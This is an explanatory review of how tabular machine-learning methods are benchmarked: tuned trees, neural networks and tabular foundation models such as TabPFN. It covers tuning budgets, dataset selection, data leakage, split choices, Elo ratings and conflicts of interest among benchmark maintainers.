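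The networks mostly did well on their own papers' datasets and badly elsewhere. TabNet, which uses attention to pick out relevant columns, had a lower error than XGBoost on all three datasets from its own paper, but on only one of the other eight. On datasets that had not appeared in a method's own paper, XGBoost's error averaged 3.3% above the best method's, while the four networks' errors averaged between 7.6% and 14.2% above it. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon could reproduce the published results on the original datasets, so faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the difference. They suggest that the inventors had either chosen datasets that suited their networks or tuned more thoroughly on those datasets.

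The networks were still useful alongside XGBoost. An ensemble of all four with XGBoost had the lowest error on 6 of the 11 datasets and was 2.3% behind the best method on average. Without XGBoost, the average gap rose to 6.9%. An ensemble of XGBoost with two older kinds of method had a gap of 3.2%, so the networks contributed something the other methods lacked.

Gorishniy and colleagues tuned the plain networks as well, and these then ranked higher. They ranked nine kinds of network on 11 datasets, where an average rank of 1 would mean first place on every dataset. The MLP averaged 4.8, ahead of several specialised designs, including TabNet at 7.5. The ResNet averaged 3.3, and only the FT-Transformer, at 1.8, did better. Most of the specialised designs had therefore not improved on a simple, tuned network.

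Their comparison with trees shows how much depends on tuning the baseline. At default settings, ensembles of FT-Transformers beat the trees on 9 of the 11 datasets. Tuning barely changed the FT-Transformers but helped the trees a great deal:

| Dataset and measure | Trees, default | Trees, tuned | FT-Transformer, default | FT-Transformer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices, error (XGBoost) | 0.462 | 0.431 | 0.454 | 0.448 |
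| Yahoo search results, error (XGBoost) | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| Forest types, accuracy (CatBoost) | 91.0% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

On the first two datasets, tuning reversed the order of XGBoost and the FT-Transformer. On the third, it cut the network's lead over CatBoost from 6.3 points to 0.5. The Yahoo result is slightly unfair to the network, because Gorishniy and colleagues did not tune it there, judging its default settings good enough. They concluded that neither family was better everywhere. The tuned networks still won on most of the 11 datasets, but they attributed this to a selection of datasets that slightly favoured networks.

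Kadra and colleagues tuned the plain network more extensively and reached the opposite conclusion to Shwartz-Ziv and Armon. They used only a nine-layer MLP and tuned its regularisation, the techniques that stop a network from memorising its training data. One such technique, dropout, switches off random units during training. The search chose which of 13 techniques to use and adjusted their strengths, for a total of 19 hyperparameters. Each method they tuned had up to four days per dataset on the same hardware, across 40 classification datasets.

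Without regularisation, the network did better than tuned XGBoost on 15 of the 40 datasets and worse on 25. With tuned regularisation, it did better on 26 and worse on 12, with two ties. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0006). Tuning accounts for almost all of the change between the network's two results, although a few of the 13 regularisation techniques also alter its structure by adding shortcuts between layers. Search time mattered too. In a separate tally, the network did better on 21 datasets and worse on 17 after 15 minutes of search, which is no real lead, and better on 30 and worse on 9 after four days.

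The tuning was less equal than the four-day limit implies. Before the search began, Kadra and colleagues had chosen the network's fixed settings, including its learning rate, to work well across the same 40 datasets, and the limit excludes that work. They also ran each comparison on only one division of the data. They did not apply the 13 techniques to the specialised networks, which they concede might have helped those networks. *Simple Modifications to Improve Tabular Neural Networks* (2021) offers some support for this, as it found that changes that improved a plain MLP could also improve other tabular networks.

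The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kadra and colleagues also found that TabNet and NODE did not significantly outperform the trees. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon did not test a tuned plain network, so they could not have seen how well one performs. The 2021 evidence was against the new architectures, but many readers took it as evidence against deep learning on tables in general. An existing plain network could provide much of the improvement that the new architectures had promised. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data*, a survey by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), described recent deep methods as often rivalling or surpassing trees.

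Most users cannot spend four days searching for settings on each dataset, so Holzmüller and colleagues tried to do the tuning once, for everybody. They took an MLP with three hidden layers and changed many details of how it prepares data, sets its initial parameters and trains. One change pulls extreme values closer to the rest so that a single huge income cannot dominate. They developed the resulting network, RealMLP, and its default settings on 118 datasets, then tested it on 90 others. To give the tree-based methods the same kind of help, they also used the 118 datasets to find new defaults for XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

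RealMLP's defaults carried over well. The gain from a fresh 50-trial search on each dataset was not much larger on the 90 new datasets than on the 118 old ones. The trees' new defaults clearly beat the software's own, but fell further short of a fresh search. On the main measure of error, RealMLP did better than the trees on the 90 datasets. On an older collection that suits trees, it was worse than CatBoost at classification and about level with it at predicting numbers. The trees also compared better with RealMLP when methods were scored on how well they rank likely cases above unlikely ones. Holzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that they allowed fewer and shallower trees than much of the literature does, and that a bug affected XGBoost on some of the test datasets.

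"Better by Default" tried RealMLP and three kinds of boosted trees at their new default settings and kept whichever did best on validation data. This took less time on average than a 50-trial search on any one of them and was about as accurate, which may be the paper's most useful result for someone with a new table and little time. The paper acknowledges that its results do not settle which architecture is best. RealMLP got improvements in data preparation and training that the other networks in the comparison did not get. When the same changes were applied to an ordinary MLP, these improvements mattered at least as much as the changes to the architecture.

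## Choosing datasets and test splits

Even when models are tuned equally, the choice of datasets can determine which one scores best, and so can how researchers prepare and split the data. RealMLP did worse than CatBoost at classification on the older collection of datasets, which Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) assembled for *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* Many later papers have used the same collection.

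### Forty-five tables on which trees won

Grinsztajn and colleagues wrote down rules for choosing their datasets. They took most of their tables from OpenML, a public repository where anyone can upload data. Each table needed at least 3,000 rows, at least four columns and more than ten rows per column. Its columns had to describe different kinds of things, which ruled out images stored as lists of pixel values. The rules also excluded artificial data, time series, and games such as poker, where a fixed rule gives the answer. Finally, they excluded easy tables, on which a simple linear model scored within 5% of both a default ResNet and default boosted trees.

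Grinsztajn and colleagues then simplified the 45 tables that remained. They cut training sets to 10,000 rows, deleted missing values, made the two classes equally common and removed categorical columns with more than 20 distinct values. This makes the tables easier to compare, but a bank's loan data has missing incomes, hundreds of postcodes and few defaults.

They tried about 400 random configurations of each method on each table. To see how the result depended on the budget, they shuffled the order of the trials 15 times. After each trial, they took the configuration with the best validation score so far and recorded its test score, so lucky validation scores don't inflate the results. The three tree-based methods, including XGBoost, beat all four networks at every budget, and the gap was still wide at the largest budget. The trees' lead was larger when the budget was measured in computing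 time instead of trials. On tables with only numerical columns, the gap was narrower, but most of it remained. On the few tables large enough for 50,000 training rows, the gap seemed to shrink in most cases.

This conclusion contradicts that of Kadra and colleagues, who favoured a heavily regularised MLP. The two differ partly because Grinsztajn and colleagues searched over fewer regularisation techniques. They also point out that Kadra and colleagues included datasets based on games with fixed rules. The regularised network did very well on these, which contributed markedly to its overall result. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded such datasets, and both choices are defensible.

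### Why those tables suited trees

To find out why the trees outperformed the networks, Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the tables and measured how the gap changed. They first smoothed the training labels, replacing each with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows, and left the test labels alone. Slight smoothing markedly reduced the trees' accuracy and barely affected the networks'. The trees had evidently been using abrupt local patterns that the networks had not learned. If the risk of default jumps at an income of 30,000, a tree can capture the jump with one threshold, while a network tends to fit a gentle slope.

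Next they varied the number of useless columns. Removing up to half the columns, least informative first, hardly affected boosted trees, which means many columns contributed little. Removing them brought the ResNet closer to the other methods, and adding columns of random noise left it further behind.

The last experiment rotated the data, which means replacing the columns with particular mixtures of them. With income and debt on comparable scales, a rotation might produce the columns

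0.8 × income + 0.6 × debt and −0.6 × income + 0.8 × debt.

A random rotation replaces each column of a table with a weighted sum of the original columns. No information is lost, since anyone who knows the weights can recover the originals. An MLP starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it learns equally well from either version. A tree splits on one column at a time, so it needs many splits on the mixed columns to approximate a single split on income. After random rotations, the ResNet scored the same as before and the other methods got worse. The ranking reversed, with the networks ahead of the trees.

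Rotation also helps explain why useless columns hurt MLPs. An MLP doesn't favor the original columns over mixtures of them, so it must learn from the data which directions are noise. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the number of training rows such a method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

Someone who knew these results could determine the winner in advance by choosing the datasets. Raw tables with many weak columns and sharp thresholds favour trees, while networks do relatively better when an expert has already removed the weak columns.

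### When the method hardly matters

McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, used much looser selection rules. They ran 19 methods on 176 classification datasets, ranging from 32 rows to over a million, and tried up to 30 configurations of each method. Nearly every method came first on at least one dataset and last on another. CatBoost ranked best on average among the methods trained from scratch on each dataset, but its average rank was only 5.5 out of 19.

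They rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method scored 1 and the worst scored 0, and called a method high-performing if it reached 0.99. Trees, networks and simple older methods each had a high performer on a similar number of datasets, with trees slightly ahead. When they raised the threshold to 0.9999, trees were the only high performers on most datasets, but by margins that may not matter to anyone using the model. A paper that counts wins can therefore report a near tie or a clear win from the same scores, depending on the threshold.

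McElfresh and colleagues also compared two low-effort strategies. A user could try trees and networks at their default settings and keep the better one, or could tune CatBoost with 30 random trials. Tuning CatBoost improved the result more on about a third of the datasets, while choosing between the families mattered more on the rest. Comparing families is therefore still useful, but a small win on one dataset is weak evidence for an architecture.

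McElfresh and colleagues' explanation of when trees win has held up less well. They reported that trees did relatively better on large tables and on tables with skewed or otherwise irregular columns. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) retested 36 of their datasets, which had been published as the TabZilla benchmark. In the original results, the trees' advantage correlated at 0.73 with the number of rows per column. After 100 tuning trials for both an MLP and boosted trees, the correlation was −0.06. Much of the apparent pattern arose because the original time and memory limits had held back the networks more than the trees.

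The same retuning improved the MLP's average rank from 10.8 to 6.1. When Tschalzev and colleagues also replaced the single validation set with five-fold cross-validation, the rank improved to 2.1, ahead of every original TabZilla entry in the comparison and just behind their retuned XGBoost at 1.8. Some of the second improvement probably comes from averaging the five models that cross-validation produces. Several later papers compared their methods only with TabZilla's stored scores, which they could have beaten without a new idea.

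### What goes into the columns

Benchmarks usually prepare every table in the same way, but practitioners often build new columns for the problem at hand. Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*. They took ten datasets from Kaggle, a website where companies run prediction contests, and rebuilt the column preparation of a leading entrant in each. They submitted each model's predictions to Kaggle, which scored them on labels hidden from the researchers, and recorded the share of the contest's entries that the model would have beaten.

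In one contest, the data included a column with over 18,000 categories. XGBoost beat 40% of the entries using its built-in handling of categories, while CatBoost beat practically all of them. When the researchers replaced each category with a number based on the outcomes of its training rows, XGBoost beat 99%. CatBoost does something similar internally, so its lead came largely from a preparation step that the other methods had lacked. Across the ten datasets, expert preparation changed the ranking considerably, narrowed the gaps and erased CatBoost's general advantage. In a fraud detection contest, the best single model beat 66% of entries with standard preparation and 99% with columns designed by experts.

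The share of entries a method beats exaggerates small differences, because many contestants submit nearly identical solutions. The researchers also ran each experiment only once. The study is therefore stronger evidence that data preparation matters than that any particular method is best. It is fair to give every method either the same standard preparation or the same expert preparation, but the two comparisons test different things and may produce different winners. *TabPrep* (2026) is an attempt to close this gap in tabular benchmarks.

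A column can also cause leakage, which means that a model has information during testing that it would not have in real use. In one dataset from the collection by Grinsztajn and colleagues, the task is to predict the tip on a New York taxi ride, and the inputs contained the total amount paid, which includes the tip. In 2025 Tschalzev and colleagues removed that column, then added the ride's duration, which had been discarded when the data was prepared. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in tips that a model accounts for. TabM is a recent network that imitates an ensemble of MLPs.

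| Version of the taxi data | LightGBM | XGBoost | MLP | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the benchmark, with the leak | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.508 | 0.550 |
| Total payment removed | 0.202 | 0.204 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| Total payment removed, ride time added | 0.621 | 0.608 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

LightGBM performed best with the leak, both networks performed best without it, and both tree-based methods performed best once the table included the ride time. Each method had 100 tuning trials in every comparison.

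### Which rows go into the test set

Leakage can also come from how someone splits the rows. Suppose a payment company has a million card transactions from January to December, each marked fraudulent or honest, and wants a model to catch fraud next year.

A random split assigns each transaction to the training or test set at random. If a thief used a stolen card 20 times in one day and a fifth of all transactions go to the test set, about 16 of those uses will be in the training data, already marked as fraud. The model can then flag the rest by recognising the card.

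A temporal split trains on earlier rows and tests on later ones. The company might train on January to September, validate on October, and test on November and December. The test then includes tricks that thieves invented after the training data ended, as real use will.

A grouped split puts related rows either all in training or all in testing. Here, each card's transactions would stay together, so the model could not raise its test score by recognising cards from training.

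The right split depends on how the model will be used. The company needs a temporal split because it wants to catch future fraud. If it also plans to sell the model to a bank whose cards the model has never seen, the split should also be grouped by card. A random split tests whether the model can fill in missing labels in last year's records, which is a real task but seldom the one a company cares about. Jiang and colleagues note that standard methods for tables assume rows are independent draws from one unchanging source. A random split can hide violations of this assumption because the training and test rows come from the same months.

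In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) inspected each of 100 datasets from existing benchmarks. Among those without other faults, they judged that 53 might change over time, but only 15 of these had the dates needed for a temporal split. They therefore assembled eight new datasets with dates, four from Kaggle contests and four from working systems at a large technology company. The tasks include predicting loan defaults and how long a restaurant will take to cook an order. The tables are much wider than usual, with a median of 261 columns.

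To isolate the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues made three temporal and three random splits of each dataset, keeping each part the same size across splits, and trained four methods with 15 seeds. XGBoost's lead over the networks was smaller with temporal splits on six of the eight datasets. They suggest that trees may be better at exploiting the leakage that random splits allow. The order of the networks changed too. When the splits were random, TabR, a network that looks up similar training rows before it predicts, overtook a plain MLP on two datasets and XGBoost on a third.

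They also ranked a wider range of methods using only temporal splits. XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9, an MLP with a richer encoding of numbers had 3.8, the plain MLP had 5.0, and TabR had 6.0, although TabR had clearly beaten boosted trees on older benchmarks. TabR may have done worse here partly because the tables were wider and partly because old rows become less useful for predicting new ones as time passes. All four researchers had helped develop TabR, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad. But three of them had also developed the richer encoding, and an ensemble that used it had the best average rank, 2.4.

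Random splits may also have affected the explanation for the trees' success. Grinsztajn and colleagues illustrated abrupt patterns with a table of Australian electricity prices. Using the two most informative columns, a default random forest was right 85% of the time and a default MLP 80%. The forest had picked up fine detail along the date column. Rubachev and colleagues list this table as leaking under a random split, because a row's answer can be inferred from rows close to it in time, and report that TabR can reach nearly 100% accuracy on it.

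Tschalzev and colleagues showed in 2025 that networks can use the dates as well as trees can if the software treats each date as a separate category. This raised the MLP's score from 0.949 to 0.992 and XGBoost's from 0.987 to 0.992, where 1 means the model ranks every positive case above every negative one. In this example, much of the trees' advantage came from how the table stored its dates. Tschalzev and colleagues do not think the random split is necessarily wrong here, since filling gaps in a past record is a legitimate task. However, the result does not measure skill at forecasting prices.

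### Checking the data behind a claim

A judge can find many of these faults without training a model. Counting the rows that appear in both the training and test data takes minutes, although near-copies take longer to find. Rubachev and colleagues found many duplicates in a dataset for predicting whether released offenders would be arrested again, and TabR made large gains on it under a random split.

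Whole datasets can also appear twice. The collection from Grinsztajn and colleagues includes the California housing data under two names, and TabZilla has two versions of one table of credit applications. The average then counts the same evidence twice. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (2024) keeps some related datasets to test how well methods perform under varying conditions, which is reasonable if nobody treats those datasets as independent evidence.

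To detect leakage, the judge should check whether each column's value would be known at the moment of prediction and whether the training data contains rows closely related to any test row. Nearly perfect scores from all methods suggest leakage. On a table of Brazilian houses, every method had an R² above 0.99 because the inputs included the rent, tax and insurance that make up the total to be predicted. Without those columns, the scores fell to about 0.83. Rubachev and colleagues found leaks in 11 of their 100 datasets, 7 of them in the collection from Grinsztajn and colleagues, and Tschalzev and colleagues later found 3 more in that collection. Fixing the leaks affected the ranking differently on different tables, so the fixes make the overall lead of tree-based models less certain but do not disprove it.

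It also helps to check where the prediction task came from and whether anyone needs the answer. *Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking* (Kohli, Feurer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to classify datasets by how tabular they are. Using it, Rubachev and colleagues judged that 25 of the 100 datasets were not inherently tabular. One contains texture measurements from photographs of leaves, a task now better suited to image networks. Thirteen datasets were synthetic or untraceable, including one for predicting which way a balance will tip, which a single formula can calculate. A new architecture may really be better on such data, but a bank would learn very little from that result.

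Authors should choose their datasets before anyone sees the results. Suppose a network beats boosted trees on 20 of 40 tables and loses on the other 20. If a paper uses 10 of the tables, chosen at random, the network has about a 3% chance of winning on 8 or more. But an author who picks the tables after seeing the scores can choose 10 on which the network won.

Choosing datasets by their results can distort the count of wins, even when it is done openly and with good intentions. McElfresh and colleagues chose the TabZilla datasets partly by how the 19 methods had scored on them. They dropped datasets on which a simple method came close to the best, and always included those on which trees had done at least 10% worse than the best method. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the share of TabZilla datasets on which networks win depends partly on these selection rules. Poor tuning also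 affected some of the selections. One dataset had qualified as hard for trees, but with better tuning, every method that Tschalzev and colleagues tried, including trees, classified its test rows perfectly.

Finally, the judge should look for results on data that the method's inventors did not pick, since the specialised networks that Shwartz-Ziv and Armon tested did worst on datasets from outside the papers that introduced them. Newer public collections make such results easier to find. *TabArena* (2025) contains 51 datasets selected from over 1,000, according to *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). A public collection becomes less independent as developers tune their methods on it, so a contest whose organiser hides the test labels provides stronger evidence.

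## Tabular foundation models against tuned trees and networks

Most methods in the comparisons so far learned each new table from scratch. A tabular foundation model is a network already trained on many other tables, and it usually predicts on a new one without further training. The best known is TabPFN, whose first version, from 2023, handled at most 1,000 training rows and 100 columns. Its successors and their rivals now top the public leaderboards, ahead of trees and networks that were each tuned over 200 configurations. These baselines are stronger than those most new architectures are tested against, but the lead shrinks or disappears on some kinds of table.

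### Learning from synthetic tables

Suppose the bank has 8,000 past applications with known outcomes and one new application. An ordinary network would adjust its parameters to fit the 8,000 rows. A current TabPFN keeps its parameters fixed, takes all 8,001 rows as one input, and outputs a probability that the new applicant will repay. Google Research's *Introducing TabFM*, which announced a rival model in June 2026, compares this to a language model learning a task from examples in its prompt.

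The ability comes from pretraining, mostly on synthetic tables. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a company report on another rival, describes the usual procedure. A program creates a random network of causes and effects, in which each variable is a noisy function of the variables that cause it. It generates rows from this network, then uses some variables as columns and one as the target. The model receives the target values for some rows and predicts them for the others, and training adjusts its parameters to make the right answers more probable. This repeats with millions of new random tables.

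The range of tables that the program can draw, with the probability of each, is the prior. Let φ be the process that generated a table, D its labelled rows, x* a new row and y* the unknown outcome. The best possible prediction is

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, φ) · p(φ | D) dφ.

The ideal prediction is an average over every process that could have produced the labelled rows, with more weight on those that fit the rows better. Suppose only two processes are possible and they are equally likely beforehand. Under the first, an applicant like this one repays with probability 0.9, and under the second with probability 0.5. If the labelled rows are four times as probable under the first process, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Nobody can compute the ideal prediction exactly for a realistic prior, so training instead minimises the average of −log q(y*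 | x*, D), where q is the network's predicted probability. That average is lowest when q equals the ideal prediction, so a well-trained network approximates it.

How well this works on a real table depends on how closely the table resembles the synthetic ones. Developers can therefore build useful tendencies into the prior, as those of TabICL, another family of these models, did by adding processes made of decision trees. Varoquaux, in *tabicl pretraining the best tabular learner*, notes that TabICL's predictions tend to change along the horizontal and vertical axes, as a decision tree's do. This preference for the original columns, which ordinary MLPs lack, helped trees win in the rotation experiments that Varoquaux ran with Grinsztajn and Oyallon.

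A prior can also leave gaps in what a model can learn. Neuralk-AI tested ten foundation models on an artificial table with eight yes-or-no columns, where the answer depends on whether the number of yeses is odd. With 5% of the labels flipped, the best possible accuracy was 95.4%. Three models reached it, two of them Neuralk-AI's own, and a fourth came close. The other six scored between 50.8% and 67.4%, where guessing would give about 50%. Few real tables contain such a pattern, but the result shows that a model with a high average score may still fail to learn a particular rule.

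### Fifty-one tables and 200 configurations

TabArena gave these models their first thorough test against tuned baselines. It selected 51 datasets from 1,053 in 13 earlier benchmarks. Each had to come from a real prediction task for which a random split was appropriate, have between 500 and 250,000 training rows, and have no data leaks that could not be fixed.

Few of the datasets used in the earlier debate met TabArena's criteria. *TabArena* reports that 1 of 11 datasets from Gorishniy and colleagues qualified, along with 1 of 11 from Shwartz-Ziv and Armon, 12 of 47 from Grinsztajn and colleagues, and 13 of 196 from McElfresh and colleagues. A dataset could fail the criteria without being bad. None of the eight from Rubachev and colleagues qualified, but those need temporal splits, which the first version of TabArena deferred.

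The team tested each tunable method with its default settings and 200 random configurations, using search ranges agreed with the method's inventors where possible. Every configuration went through eight-fold cross-validation, with a limit of one hour per training split. The team repeated this procedure on 30 divisions of each smaller dataset into training and test rows, and on 9 divisions of each larger one. It trained about 25 million models, which took about 15 years of computing time.

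The team also built an ensemble for each method by taking a weighted average of the predictions from its different configurations. CatBoost ranked first with tuning alone, but TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP, in that order, all ranked above it once ensembling was added. A paper that compares a new method with a single tuned RealMLP therefore uses a weaker baseline than the same search could have produced. Validating on one held-out part of the training data, as most earlier studies did, also made every method look worse and favoured methods that already average several models.

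The version of TabPFN available at the time accepted up to 10,000 training rows and 500 columns. On the 33 datasets within those limits, it outperformed the tuned and ensembled alternatives by a large margin. The best ordinary networks matched or slightly outperformed boosted trees. *TabArena* calls the contest between trees and networks a false dichotomy, because an ensemble of both did better than any single method. The baselines might have been stronger with Bayesian search instead of random search, and nobody added expert-designed columns, which might have changed the ranking.

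*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark, found no dominant winner among trees, networks and TabPFN across 3,030 datasets. But it ran every method at default or standard settings, so it cannot show how TabPFN compares with tuned baselines. It also screened datasets with a language model that saw only descriptions and column names, which could miss many of the faults that made TabArena's creators reject datasets. Using so many datasets makes chance matter much less, but it does not remove systematic faults in the data.

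### What an Elo lead means

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Two models "play" on every split of every dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, the expected share of wins for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for each loss, or an expected win rate of 91%. Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that its September model leads Google's TabFM by 84 points on TabArena. (The ratings in the paper's leaderboard, 1866 and 1780, differ by 86.) For an 84-point lead, the formula gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 0.617), or about 62%.

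Elo ratings don't reflect the size of each win. Suppose A beats B on 62 of 100 tables by 0.1 percentage points of accuracy and loses on the other 38 by 2 points. A would be about 84 Elo points ahead, although its average accuracy would be 0.7 points lower. Elo ratings also summarize results against the whole field, so they predict any particular pairing only roughly. A slower version of the September model, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, leads an extended version of TabFM called TabFM+ by 87 points, which implies a win rate of 62%, but the actual rate was 57%.

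TabArena therefore also reports improvability, the percentage by which a model's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each dataset, so lower is better. TabFM (6.1%) and TabFM+ (5.8%) beat TabPFN-3.5 (7.0%) on improvability, although both have lower Elo ratings. Prior Labs traces most of the gap with TabFM+ to two datasets that both models predict almost perfectly. This explanation is reasonable because improvability exaggerates small differences between nearly perfect scores. If the highest possible score is 1, a model that scores 0.998 has an improvability of 50% when the best method scores 0.999, though hardly any user would notice the difference. Readers need both measures, and ideally the raw scores.

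### Grouped and large tables

In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) looked for the conditions in which foundation models fail, whereas TabArena covers those in which they do best. Their benchmark, BeyondArena, appeared in June 2026 and contains 142 datasets chosen from 1,128. It adds temporal splits, grouped splits, text columns and tables with up to a million training rows. They compared 11 models, three of them foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT). To save computing time, they tried 25 random configurations of each tunable model instead of 200.

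The foundation models did best on small tables and random splits. They significantly outperformed every other method on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional method on another 20%. They were clearly behind on the remaining 42 datasets. Tuned networks and trees led on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. Tuning the networks and trees for longer would probably have widened these leads, so the small search makes the foundation models' losses more convincing. It also means that some of the foundation models' narrow wins might disappear if the search covered 200 configurations.

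TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT could not practically run on tables with more than 100,000 rows, so Purucker and colleagues filled in the models' missing results with those of an untuned random forest. This helps explain why the foundation models also seemed weak at first on temporal data, wide tables and columns with many categories. Of the temporal datasets, 57% had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others, and the wide tables and many-category tables had a similar imbalance.

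They checked in two ways whether the filled-in scores had exaggerated the foundation models' weaknesses. On the 120 datasets with at most 100,000 rows, where no scores were missing, the foundation models closed much of the gap. On the 22 larger datasets, they tested TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3, which can both run at that size, and both fell far behind. In a regression on all the dataset properties together, only two significantly worsened the best foundation model's rank: more than 100,000 rows and a grouped split. The filled-in scores had exaggerated some of the weaknesses, but the weaknesses on large datasets and grouped splits were real.

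The choice of split could change how the models rank. Purucker and colleagues compared model rankings under the correct grouped split and a random split for two grouped datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The values were 0.49 and 0.60, so about a quarter of the pairs swapped places on one dataset and a fifth on the other. They chose these two datasets as examples, so the effect may be smaller on other datasets.

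### TabPFN-3.5 and its rivals

Prior Labs released TabPFN-3.5 on September 14, 2026. The table compares it with conventional methods on TabArena's 51 datasets. Training time is in seconds per 1,000 rows and includes the search.

| Method | Elo at default settings | Elo, tuned and ensembled | Improvability | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | not tuned | 7.0% | 1.8 |
| RealMLP | 1217 | 1474 | 14.3% | 2,951 |
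| LightGBM | 1178 | 1404 | 16.4% | 417 |
| CatBoost | 1355 | 1394 | 16.1% | 1,346 |
| XGBoost | 1203 | 1352 | 17.1% | 693 |

For the conventional methods, the improvability and training times are those of the tuned and ensembled versions. The times are only roughly comparable, because Prior Labs timed the foundation models again under improved conditions but kept TabArena's original times for the other methods.

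Insufficient tuning is unlikely to explain a lead this large, because the search and ensembling together raised RealMLP by 257 points and it still trails by 392. That gap implies a win rate of about nine in ten against RealMLP.

The result was closer on BeyondArena, where TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall but tuned and ensembled MLPs still led on grouped, temporal and large datasets. On grouped and temporal tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 about matched the best baselines.

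Part of TabPFN-3.5's performance on grouped data came from a change in procedure. Suppose a table contains patients from 20 hospitals, and the test patients come from hospitals that are not in the training data. BeyondArena removes the hospital column from such tables. Tuned methods still benefit from the grouping because their validation splits keep each hospital's patients together, which favours settings that carry over to new hospitals. A foundation model used without tuning doesn't get this benefit, so Prior Labs gave TabPFN the grouping column (here, the hospital) as an input. On grouped tables, excluding the large ones, this raised TabPFN-3.5 from 1240 to 1288 Elo and from sixth place to first. With the large tables included, it rose from 1187 to 1267 and from ninth to fourth.

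The change has some merit, since a real user would have the column. Purucker and colleagues had already found that their preparation of grouped data put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage. Prior Labs also tried several ways of giving the column to the other model families and used the one that helped TabFM most. But it tested those models only at default settings, so tuned and ensembled baselines might have gained too. It also appears to have chosen among the options by their benchmark scores, which is a mild form of tuning on the test data. The first place on smaller grouped tables is therefore less secure than the lead on TabArena.

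TabPFN-3.5 also came first on five other benchmarks. On four of these, STRABLE, MulTaBench, TALENT and ScoringBench, Prior Labs took the baselines' scores from earlier publications instead of rerunning them. Copied scores are more reliable when a benchmark fixes the splits and the scoring code, as these largely do. For ScoringBench, Prior Labs also reran the older TabPFN-3 and got within 0.1% of its published result. The larger problem is that the comparisons leave out models released after a benchmark's publication. STRABLE and MulTaBench appeared in May 2026, before TabFM, so a first place there is partly a win over older competitors. On an eighth benchmark, for time-series forecasting, TabPFN-3.5 placed sixth of 29, behind specialised models.

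TabPFN-3.5-Thinking ranked first on four of the seven benchmarks in the report's opening table. It uses more computation per prediction than the standard model, and Prior Labs keeps the method secret. Customers can use it only through the company's API, an online service that returns predictions, or through a paid enterprise installation. Outsiders can therefore score its predictions but cannot check how it produces them. Anyone can download the standard model, which still had a higher Elo rating than every rival on TabArena. The standard model's licence permits research and internal evaluation but forbids benchmarking for procurement decisions, so the bank would need a commercial agreement before using its own test to choose a supplier.

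TabPFN-3.5's lead on TabArena lasted about two months. On the official leaderboard of November 16, 2026, LimiX-2 and NVIDIA's Kumo-Tabular were both ahead of Seldon, an open model from Neuralk-AI that ranked fourth of 109 entries. Seldon won more than half of its comparisons with TabPFN-3.5. All four are foundation models, and they still lead tuned trees, though the order among them is changing quickly. Neuralk-AI restricted its main BeyondArena results to random splits because its models do not represent temporal or grouped structure.

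The results in Neuralk-AI's report also depend on the benchmark. Against Kumo-Tabular, Seldon won 35% to 38% of comparisons on the two public benchmarks and 54% on TabBench, which Neuralk-AI selected and runs itself. TabBench contains only classification tasks and uses a different scoring rule, which may explain some of the difference. Neuralk-AI's other model, Seldon+, is available only through an API, and all of its published scores come from the company's own runs.

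### When benchmark maintainers also build models

Five of TabArena's seven authors are listed as contributors to TabPFN-3.5. Four of BeyondArena's ten authors are affiliated with Prior Labs, and two others helped develop the rival TabICLv2. TabPFN-3.5 came first on seven benchmarks, five of which share at least one author with it. Grinsztajn, who led the 2022 study in which trees won, is now one of the main developers of TabPFN-3.5.

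The benchmark papers disclose these ties, and few people without a stake know enough to maintain a benchmark. Still, maintainers make many small decisions that can favour one model, such as how to prepare grouped data or what score to assign when a model fails to run. They also know the datasets unusually well. BeyondArena reported in June that foundation models were weak on grouped data, and by September Prior Labs had changed its synthetic tables to include more grouped data and more columns. Benchmarks should guide research in this way, but the change makes BeyondArena a less independent test of TabPFN-3.5 than it was of earlier models.

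Several facts suggest that any favouritism is limited. BeyondArena published unflattering results for its authors' own models, and competitors have since overtaken TabPFN-3.5 on TabArena. The code and individual results are public, so others can recompute the ratings. TabPFN-3.5 also came first on TALENT and ScoringBench, which share no authors with it, although Prior Labs ran its own model on both.

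### Contamination

A network trained only on synthetic tables cannot have memorised the test rows of a real one, so the success of TabPFN and Seldon is much easier to interpret than that of a model whose training data might contain the benchmark. Developers can still fit a synthetically trained network to a benchmark indirectly, by changing the prior or architecture until the scores improve. One common version of the TALENT comparison drops 26 of 300 datasets because they were used during the development of TabPFN or TabICLv2.

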